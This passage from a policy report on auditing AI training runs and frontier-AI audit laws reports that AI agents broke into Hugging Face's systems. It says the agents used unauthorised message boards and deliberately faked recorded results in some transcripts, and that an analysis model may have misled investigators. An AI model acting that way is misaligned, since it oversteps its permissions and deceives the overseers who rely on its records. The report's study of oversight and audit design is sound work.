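| Compulsory insurance | A claim that the policy covers | Ceilings and exclusions may leave little to pay out |
| Personal sign-off | A named person's failure to do the required work | Good engineers may refuse to sign |

Fixed penalties suit breached limits because the authority doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money. It should be able to penalise an auditor for skipping a required test even if the declaration turns out to be accurate. Otherwise careless auditors would be penalised only when a declaration happened to be false. Penalising every false opinion would be simpler, but it would punish an auditor that did all the required work and was still deceived by an excellent forgery.

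Insurance can cover claims that the auditor can't afford, and an insurer may charge a careless firm more or insist on better tests. But how much victims receive depends on the policy's terms. PIP's insurer, Allianz, tried to cancel its policy because PIP had lied about the gel, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. A court made Allianz pay, but only up to the policy's €3 million ceiling. An authority could require auditors' policies to pay victims even when the developer or auditor had lied, and let the insurer recover the money from whoever was responsible. The auditor should still pay part of each claim, or it would have less reason to be careful.

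Personal sign-off would make a named engineer or partner responsible for the opinion. Nobody could recover $1 billion from one person, but the authority could ban that person from signing again. A ban is a more believable threat than closing one of only three audit firms, because the signer's firm could continue with other staff. Germany's audit regulator punished individual EY auditors as well as the firm after Wirecard. To make this fair, the authority would have to give signers a right to see the evidence and protect them from dismissal if they refuse to sign.

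## METR's investigation at OpenAI and the dispute over access and publication

An engineer who signs an opinion on a training run needs a right to see the evidence. Outside evaluators of AI models have the closest recent experience with this. They spent much of 2026 negotiating with developers over which records they could see and what they could publish.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let a small outside team investigate the agents' behaviour.

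### The terms OpenAI set

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, describes the terms of its investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The visit was originally planned for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited the team back twice in August to examine more data. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models.

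METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the investigation, such as which models had taken part and whether the agents had tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already published for incidents of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. The Decoder reported that METR had acknowledged that a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months.

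OpenAI also limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. According to the company itself, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the compromise of its systems continued after 13 July.

The team couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The team also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly. It had to ask for datasets, and OpenAI provided several.

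METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR stated at the top of that version that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text noted a removal.

METR also admits it knew that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. An auditor that depends on a developer's goodwill for future access would feel the same pressure even if it were unpaid.

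### What the records could and couldn't establish

By its last visit, the team had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and copies of more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. It also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

For the first two visits, the team had only about 285 transcripts, roughly a fifth of those it eventually saw. OpenAI had picked these 285 by searching for signs of the break-in. METR says the extra data it received later substantially deepened its understanding and led it to revise the report significantly.

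To test whether the larger set was complete, METR drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. It concluded that agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it.

An auditor could test a developer's job records in a similar way. It could pick chips and hours at random from an inventory of the data centre, then ask the developer to show what each chip was doing at that time. With 100 draws, the auditor would have a 99% chance of hitting an undeclared run that used 5% of the chip-hours, and a 63% chance of hitting one that used 1%. The auditor would also need to test some of the jobs it was shown.

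About 7% of the transcripts contained steps whose recorded results the agents had deliberately faked. METR found only small, obvious experiments of this kind but couldn't rule out more sophisticated ones. It also thought it possible, though unlikely, that agents had altered the messages before OpenAI copied them. Financial auditors worry mainly about managers who falsify records, but here a company's own software agents had tampered with them, so an honest developer could unknowingly give an auditor false logs. Daily hashes of the logs would reveal only tampering that occurred after the hashes were taken.

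Most of the transcripts were extremely long, so METR's team relied heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR caught errors in the analysis, some of them late, and couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled the team. An auditor checking a compute figure could avoid most of this problem, because ordinary software can add up chip-hours. Searching billions of documents for dangerous material may require an AI model, in which case the auditor should use one from another developer.

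### Promises of employee-like access

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, cited the Hugging Face incident as one of two reasons for slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

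Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the private talks, who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish and feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the two sides had discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

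Another person, who knew about the labs' past dealings with evaluators, told Reuters that the information a lab most wants to protect can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. This problem is acute for compute audits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as its example of commercially sensitive material that the company can't share publicly, and a training run declaration contains that information.

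Anthropic published that update on 15 October, two days after the Reuters story, to announce that a METR team had started work. The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

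The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) considers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings relied on the redacted material.

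METR still disagreed with Anthropic under these terms. The same day, METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), after seeing a private version of the report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders learned of the disagreement without seeing all the evidence behind it.

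On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on 12 September. OpenAI says assessors will receive "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs.

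Apollo's terms are the most detailed. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence, but it may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

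METR's first assessment under the November agreement comes closer to an audit of a training run. It concerns OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and METR will be able to sample saved model states and the text the model produced during training. An auditor checking data would want much the same records, but METR will use them to look for misaligned behaviour. The agreement also covers only that run, so METR wouldn't be able to notice an undeclared one.

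All this access remains voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation requiring embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, and wrote that Anthropic would formalise its own first steps over time. When it announced its partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in September, Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

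There is also no settled way to pay for the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for it. Under Anthropic's own conditions, evaluators cannot depend financially on the company they evaluate. An authority considering Accenture as an auditor would therefore want to know whether any of Anthropic's investment would go to Accenture, and what other business the two companies do together.

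### The dismissals at OpenAI

During these talks, a dispute about contact with METR became public. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

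The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, but Korbak said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

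Outsiders can't tell from these accounts what the researchers shared, so they can't judge who is right. But auditors depend on employees to explain what the records mean, and employees who aren't sure what they may tell an auditor will probably say less. An authority could require, as a condition of each exemption, that staff be allowed to answer the auditor's questions about the declared run. It could also appoint someone to settle confidentiality disputes before anyone loses a job.

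### METR's ties to the companies it evaluates

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), by Gyges, argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent, and has only such authority over Anthropic as the company could take away. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges points out that the accounting profession would generally consider an accountant to have a conflict of interest after living with or dating someone at the audited company.

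METR says accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority, and that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest. It relies on donations, although AI companies have given it free access to their models.

METR relies on donations, which makes it more financially independent than the auditors of Enron or Wirecard, whose clients paid them. It still has social ties to people at developers, and disclosing those ties doesn't remove their influence. Such ties may be hard to avoid at present because few people can read a frontier developer's records and many of them know one another. An authority could at least bar anyone with a close personal relationship at a developer from working on that developer's audit. It could also solve the problem of developers revoking access by withdrawing the exemption of any developer that did so.

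### Whether more computing power can replace access

Developers and auditors usually argue about how deeply the auditor may look inside a model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether an auditor with less access could compensate with other resources. For each of three tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model's inner workings the probe could access, how many queries it could make, and how large it was.

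| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect whether the developer passed off the response to a different input as the real one | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the inner layers, especially the early ones |
| Detect lies in a model's replies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one inner layer, with modest gains from more queries and a larger probe |

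In some cases the researchers could reach the same accuracy with less access by using more queries or a larger probe. They suggest that auditors and developers could bargain over access, queries and probe size together instead of access alone. Access also had diminishing returns. When the probe was tested on kinds of lies it hadn't been trained on, more access didn't always help, but a larger probe still did.

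None of the tasks involved checking a training run declaration. In the study, "data" means questions put to a finished model, and "compute" means the size of the auditor's probe. Most of the audited models were tiny, and Goyal and colleagues note that better methods might achieve more with the same resources. The manipulation task is closest to a declaration audit because it concerns whether a developer reported the truth, and access was decisive in that task.

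An auditor checking a declaration could still make up for some gaps in what the developer provides. If the developer withheld detailed utilisation records, the auditor could use independent electricity readings to estimate rough bounds on the chip-hours. With more computing power, it could re-run more of the training and rely less on the developer's explanations. But it couldn't re-run any training without the data, the code and the saved model states.

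### Rights to see, test and publish

The dispute between evaluators and AI companies often treats access as one thing, but an auditor's right to see a record differs from its right to copy or test it, and from its right to publish what it finds. METR saw a great deal at OpenAI and could analyse what it received, but could publish only what OpenAI didn't redact. An auditor of compute and data would need the following:

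| Right | To check compute | To check data |
|---|---|---|
| See | Internal logs for every chip the developer controls, including those outside the declared run | The whole dataset, the training code and the saved model states |
| Copy or test | Hashes of the logs to take away, and freedom to recalculate totals and run test jobs | Hashes of the files, and freedom to search all of them and re-run segments of its choice |
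| Publish | Whether the run stayed within its limit | Whether the data met the permit's conditions |

Auditors need a broad right of access because the developer shouldn't choose what evidence they see. OpenAI may have honestly tried to find the relevant transcripts, but the first set it provided left out most of them. An auditor who receives only logs labelled with the declared run's name can check the total but can't tell whether part of the run is missing.

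The right to copy can be much narrower. An auditor rarely needs to take the logs or data out of the building if it keeps their hashes and the developer has to preserve the originals. But the auditor must be able to run its own software on the logs and data, because if the developer's engineers run every query and hand over the results, the auditor is checking their answers instead of the records.

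Testing can also take a lot of computing power. Suppose the developer in the earlier example divided its 9 × 10^25 FLOP run into as many steps as Open-1B, and saved the model's state before each step the auditor chose. Re-running 300 of the 80,957 steps would take about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, that is roughly 230,000 chip-hours, or 1,000 chips for ten days, and would cost about $460,000 at $2 an hour. METR used free credits of similar value at OpenAI. A developer that supplies the computing power can limit how much the auditor tests, so the authority should either set a minimum amount in the permit or pay for the computing power from a levy.

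An auditor of a declaration needs much less freedom to publish than METR does. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra, who worked on the OpenAI investigation but was writing in a personal capacity, says that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify cleanly, so scientists need the evidence to form their own views. But a statement that a run used 9 × 10^25 FLOP is precise enough to verify if the counting rules are clear, so the authority can use a short opinion from the auditor.

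Cotra also argues that if an evaluator publishes only its verdict, outsiders can't tell whether it did a good job, and companies can more easily get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. That argument still applies, so someone outside the audit firm must be able to examine its evidence, even if the public can't, to catch sham audits like those of BF Borgers.

### How far trade secrets justify limits

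Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others tried to reach its internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An audit firm that held the training records of several developers would be a more attractive target than METR.

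A secure room would remove much of this risk. The auditor would examine the records on isolated machines at the developer's site and take away only hashes, test results and notes that both sides had checked for secrets, so someone who later broke into the auditor's network wouldn't find the training data. The auditor would still need to leave its full working papers sealed at the site, or give them to the authority, so a back-checker could examine them.

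Auditors who work in a secure room still remember what they saw there. The labs' proposed ban on working at a competitor addresses this, but its effect depends on whether it applies to individuals or firms. With five developers and three audit firms, a ban on firms would leave two developers without an auditor. METR already has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A ban on individuals, perhaps lasting some months after an audit ends, would be more practical. The drawback is that each auditor would see fewer developers' clusters, and someone who has seen several is better at recognising an implausible utilisation figure.

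The proposal to have lab staff watch evaluators is harder to justify. An observer could stop an auditor from photographing a screen, but would also learn which records made the auditor suspicious and might discourage employees from speaking frankly. If the records were hashed beforehand, the developer couldn't alter them unnoticed, but it could still prepare excuses. An authority could allow observers in the secure room but keep them out of interviews and away from the random selection of samples.

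A fixed-form opinion would limit what rivals learn from publication. The form might state only whether the run stayed within its limit, whether the data met the conditions, what level of assurance the auditor gives and whether the developer refused any evidence. Leaving out the exact compute total would also help conceal how much data the developer used. Rivals who believed that the model had 200 billion active parameters could put a published total of 9 × 10^25 FLOP into the 6ND formula and estimate that the developer had trained it on about 75 trillion tokens.

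The form must allow the auditor to report unfavorable findings. METR's right to disclose redactions and Apollo's right to disclose refused attestations are useful precedents, because neither requires the evaluator to reveal the confidential information. If the missing evidence matters, the auditor should qualify its opinion, as the accounting standards already require, and the developer should have no power to edit that qualification.

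The exact figures and detailed evidence could go to the authority alone. This would answer the objection that publication helps competitors, while still letting someone other than the auditor check the work. But the public would then depend on the authority, which might overlook a breach by an important national company. Such leniency would be as hard for outsiders to detect as it is in the PCAOB's inspections. Foreign governments would have even less reason to trust a report they couldn't see.

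Developers may also distrust the authority, because a government that holds every developer's training records could leak them, lose them to hackers or use them for other purposes. The authority could instead keep only the declared figures, the hashes and the auditor's findings, and inspect the underlying records at the developer's site when it needs to. It would then hold fewer secrets, but back-checks would depend on the developer's cooperation.

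## Illinois's audit law, the FRONTIER Act and proposed assurance levels

METR examined OpenAI's records because OpenAI invited it to. From 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and a bill in Congress would add government-licensed auditors for the very largest. Both measures use training compute to decide which developers they cover, but neither would require an auditor to certify the compute figure.

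### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). California and New York had already passed similar laws on the most capable AI models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Neither law requires a yearly outside audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

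The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The audit duty applies to a developer of such a model if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

From 1 January 2028 these developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The Act defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with certain weapons, serious misconduct by an unsupervised model, or a model evading control. The audit duty also starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days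 after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section of the Act that covers the framework, the public report on each new model, and the regular summaries of risks from internal use that developers send to the state.

The auditor doesn't need a licence but must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". AI auditors don't yet have an agreed set of such standards, as accountants do. The Act also doesn't specify whether the auditor must give reasonable or limited assurance, so two firms could sign similar reports after doing very different amounts of work.

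Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. An auditor therefore can't own shares in its client, but the Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether a large consulting contract like Andersen's with Enron would count. The developer chooses and pays the auditor and can keep the same firm indefinitely.

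The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can make the auditor read them on its own premises and can restrict note-taking, copying and removal. The Act doesn't expressly give the auditor a right to run its own tests. An auditor that can't keep copies would also struggle to show a back-checker what it had relied on.

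### What Illinois will see of the audit

The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material departures, and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also describe the methods used and disclose conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as it safely can, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

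The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. A separate clause gives them access to the report on request, but again "with redactions", so they have no express right to read the full report. The Illinois General Assembly seems to have expected officials to obtain full reports sometimes, because it exempted unredacted reports and auditors' working papers in officials' possession from public records requests.

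A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. It sets no penalty for auditors, though one that copied old working papers, as BF Borgers did, might break other laws. It also doesn't assign anyone to inspect auditors' files.

### Two kinds of auditor in the FRONTIER Act

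Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the federal FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Its five original cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the sponsors took the bill from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

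The FRONTIER Act was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Representative Suhas Subramanyam had pressed for a committee vote that month and wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face incident (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

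The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a yearly compliance audit much like Illinois's and add continuous assessment of the largest developers by a licensed "independent verification organization" ("verifier" in the table). The requirements in all three columns apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

| | Illinois audit | Federal compliance audit | Federal verifier |
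|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending in three years | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending in three years |
| Licence for the auditor | No | No | Yes |
| Reports | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Auditor's conclusion | Whether the developer substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and reports | Whether the developer substantially complied with its own framework | Whether the developer's safeguards are adequate |
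| Highest penalty for the developer | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

Because the federal bill's penalty applies daily, a developer that went 90 days without its compliance audit could owe up to $90 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

The FRONTIER Act's compliance auditor would work under almost the same rules on competence, conflicts and fees as an auditor in Illinois, and would also have a right to timely access to the developer's staff and systems. Federal officials would probably see more than Illinois officials. One clause gives them only a redacted audit report, but another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the unredacted version to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new position.

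### How a licensed verifier would work

To get a licence, a firm would submit a plan describing its methods and the technical qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary would have to find that the plan was adequate and the firm independent of the AI industry. The developer would still choose and pay one of the licensed firms as its verifier, subject to rules the Under Secretary would write on conflicts of interest and funding.

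The verifier could examine unredacted records, question staff and inspect systems. The developer could impose only security rules narrowly tailored to protect its secrets, and the verifier would have to report any material limit on its access. The verifier would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit a finding before the government saw it. The developer would then have 14 days to say what it would fix, and the verifier would have seven more days to judge whether those fixes were enough.

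The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. This is the closest either measure comes to the back-checks in Gujarat. But these assessments would not have to be regular or random, and the Under Secretary could go years without ordering one.

If the verifier determined that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours at most. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days and, after a fuller process, for renewable periods of 90 days. The verifier would know that its referral might halt its client's most valuable product, a position similar to EY's at Wirecard.

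The bill would ban verifiers from knowingly making a material misrepresentation or omission. A senior person would sign each report, certifying that it was accurate and complete and that the firm had no conflicts of interest. But the fines in this part of the bill apply to developers, so a dishonest verifier would mainly risk losing its licence. A verifier could also lose its licence if models it had assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

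Licensed verifiers would also be broadly protected from lawsuits if a catastrophe occurred. Victims could sue only for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Under such a rule, the women who sued TÜV Rheinland over their breast implants, alleging carelessness, would have had no claim. Compliance auditors, who need no licence, would not get this protection.

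### Licensing by the Commerce Department

The licensing system would depend heavily on whether the Under Secretary could make decisions without political interference. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official, and the bill contains no protection against dismissal. Expert panels could advise on licences but couldn't make the decisions.

Recent events at the department's existing AI centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests new models, give some cause for concern. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises a report by The Information that in October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to the White House science director and the national cyber director, whom the Commerce Secretary had invited six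 months earlier to co-manage the centre.

The US centre for AI safety had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that this raised concerns about the centre's independence.

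The FRONTIER Act would give the licensing power to the new Under Secretary, not to CAISSI. Both would be in the same department, however, and a White House that can redirect the staff of one could put pressure on the other. It might do so to spare a favoured company a strict verifier or to make life harder for a company it disliked, and it could do either without anyone bribing or threatening an auditor.

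The sponsors did anticipate that the AI industry might capture the verifiers. Every year the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report on how many verifiers had licences, whether they could meet demand, and what threatened their independence from the industry, and would recommend changes. The report would not have to cover the independence of the licensing official.

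### Preemption of state audits

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing new requirements that AI developers disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, names SB 315 among the laws this clause targets. If Congress passed the bill soon, Illinois's first audits might never take place.

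The clause is broad enough to affect training run declarations too. States couldn't require a developer to disclose facts about a model's training, or to give an auditor access to training data, if the requirement related to catastrophic risk. If the federal audits left out compute and data, a state could do little to add them.

A developer can comply with the Illinois Act by following a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent, but only if that law requires equivalent independent audits. Illinois would then keep some say over whether the federal audits were good enough.

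### Whether anyone would check compute or data

Neither measure explicitly requires developers to declare how much compute they used or what data they trained on, or requires auditors to verify this information. The public reports on new models cover matters such as release dates, languages and intended uses. Developers must also register with the government, but the details they provide on the form are names, addresses, owners and contacts.

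This leaves a gap in the rules on who needs an audit. Suppose a developer with $600 million in revenue calculates that its largest model took 9.5 × 10^25 operations, concludes that Illinois's Act doesn't apply to it, and hires no auditor. If the true total was 1.05 × 10^26, no auditor would catch the mistake. The developer might have made it in good faith, because the definition includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't say how to count attention, discarded trials or synthetic data.

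An employee could report the error, but the whistleblower protections in the Illinois General Assembly's text mainly cover staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who keeps chip records might not be among them, though the state's general whistleblower law might protect that engineer.

The financial tests are easier to check than the compute test because accountants already audit revenue and spending. The financial tests can also show when a denial deserves a closer look. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million at the figures used earlier for V3, which were 400 trillion operations a second per chip and $2 per chip-hour. A developer that spent $1 billion on AI could have afforded such a run, but its accounts wouldn't show whether it had trained one large model or many small ones.

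The gap hardly matters at present for the biggest companies, because they have little chance of passing as small developers. It would matter much more for an exempted run.

An auditor might still come across compute or data indirectly. If a developer promised in its framework to run new safety tests whenever training compute rose fourfold, a compliance auditor would have to look at compute records to see whether the developer had kept the promise. But the developer writes the framework and could leave out such a promise.

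Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order suspending a model would also cover later models trained in substantial part on that model's outputs, unless the Secretary decided otherwise. To enforce this, officials would need to know what data the later models were trained on, but the bill doesn't require the verifier to find out.

The verifier's main opinion is also very different from certifying a declaration. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would have to weigh, for example, faster drug research against a small chance of a pandemic. Its conclusion would rest largely on forecasts, like those of UN carbon offset verifiers, and another competent firm could disagree in good faith.

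### The four AI Assurance Levels

An "audit" can mean anything from a few weeks of testing to years of inspection, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels. Each level indicates how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves and which kinds of error the auditor hasn't ruled out. The dates in the last column are the paper's estimates from January 2026.

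| Level | Time | Typical access | Rough cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, statements by the company | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training logs and data, compute allocation records, interviews across several teams | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
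| 3, high | Several years | Full access to models and training data, detailed compute accounting, authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything in level 3, plus tamper-evident logs, inspection of sites and testing of chips | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At level 1, the auditor largely takes the company's word for anything it can't check by querying the model. It might conclude that, in three weeks of testing, the model didn't reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions wouldn't call this an audit.

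At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it has examined directly. It might repeat some of the company's safety tests and check that the model it examined is the one customers use. These checks could expose carelessness or selective reporting, but the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it and that the parts it sampled are typical. The auditor also can't detect undisclosed training runs.

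Level 3 is the lowest level at which the auditor could say that no undeclared run had exceeded an agreed size. The auditor would need continuous compute accounting, which tracks what all of the company's chips are used for, and cryptographic records of the kind proposed for proof-of-training-data. The paper also requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit at this level. A Level 3 audit could still miss a very sophisticated deception, such as the company compromising the monitoring equipment.

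At level 4, the auditor assumes that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. Several teams with no shared dependencies would check the same facts and inspect data centres at short notice. They would take apart some chips to look for tampering, and insiders could earn rewards for revealing hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues call this level "treaty-grade" because they think rival countries such as the United States and China could rely on it to check compliance with an agreement. They borrow the standard from arms control because auditors have no established definition of very high assurance. They expect that governments would have to take part.

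The two upper levels did not exist when the paper came out, and the estimated dates depended on large investments starting soon. The embedded evaluations that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in autumn 2026 come closest to level 2, though each covers only certain questions.

Checking an honest developer's compute total might require only part of what level 3 offers, because an auditor can add up one run's chip-hours without studying the model's behaviour. But according to the paper, an auditor at the lower levels will probably have to take claims about compute on trust. An authority that accepted a level 1 or 2 audit of a training run declaration would get an independent review of the paperwork but little protection against a developer that showed the auditor false records.

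Brundage and colleagues stress that auditors should examine the whole company, since a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. A developer might show the auditor its best-controlled product while a riskier model runs internally. They also suggest treating gaps in a company's compute records as a warning sign, because the company may have lost track of its own activity or be hiding some of it.

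Some of the paper's 48 listed contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work if more developers needed audits. This is a reason to have someone without a stake in the market check the cost and readiness estimates, though it doesn't make the assurance levels wrong. Not every contributor endorsed every claim.

### Platform audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

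The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users to pay for a yearly independent audit. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, such as explaining its recommendation systems and reducing risks to elections and children.

The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must agree not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or charge a fee that depends on the result. These rules are more specific than Illinois's, although the platform still chooses the auditor.

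Platforms published the first round of reports in late 2024, and the big accounting firms did most of the audits. EY audited Google's and Meta's services, the consulting firm FTI audited X, and the AI company Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. EY was already the financial auditor of both Google's parent company and Meta, so it could lose other fees from each.

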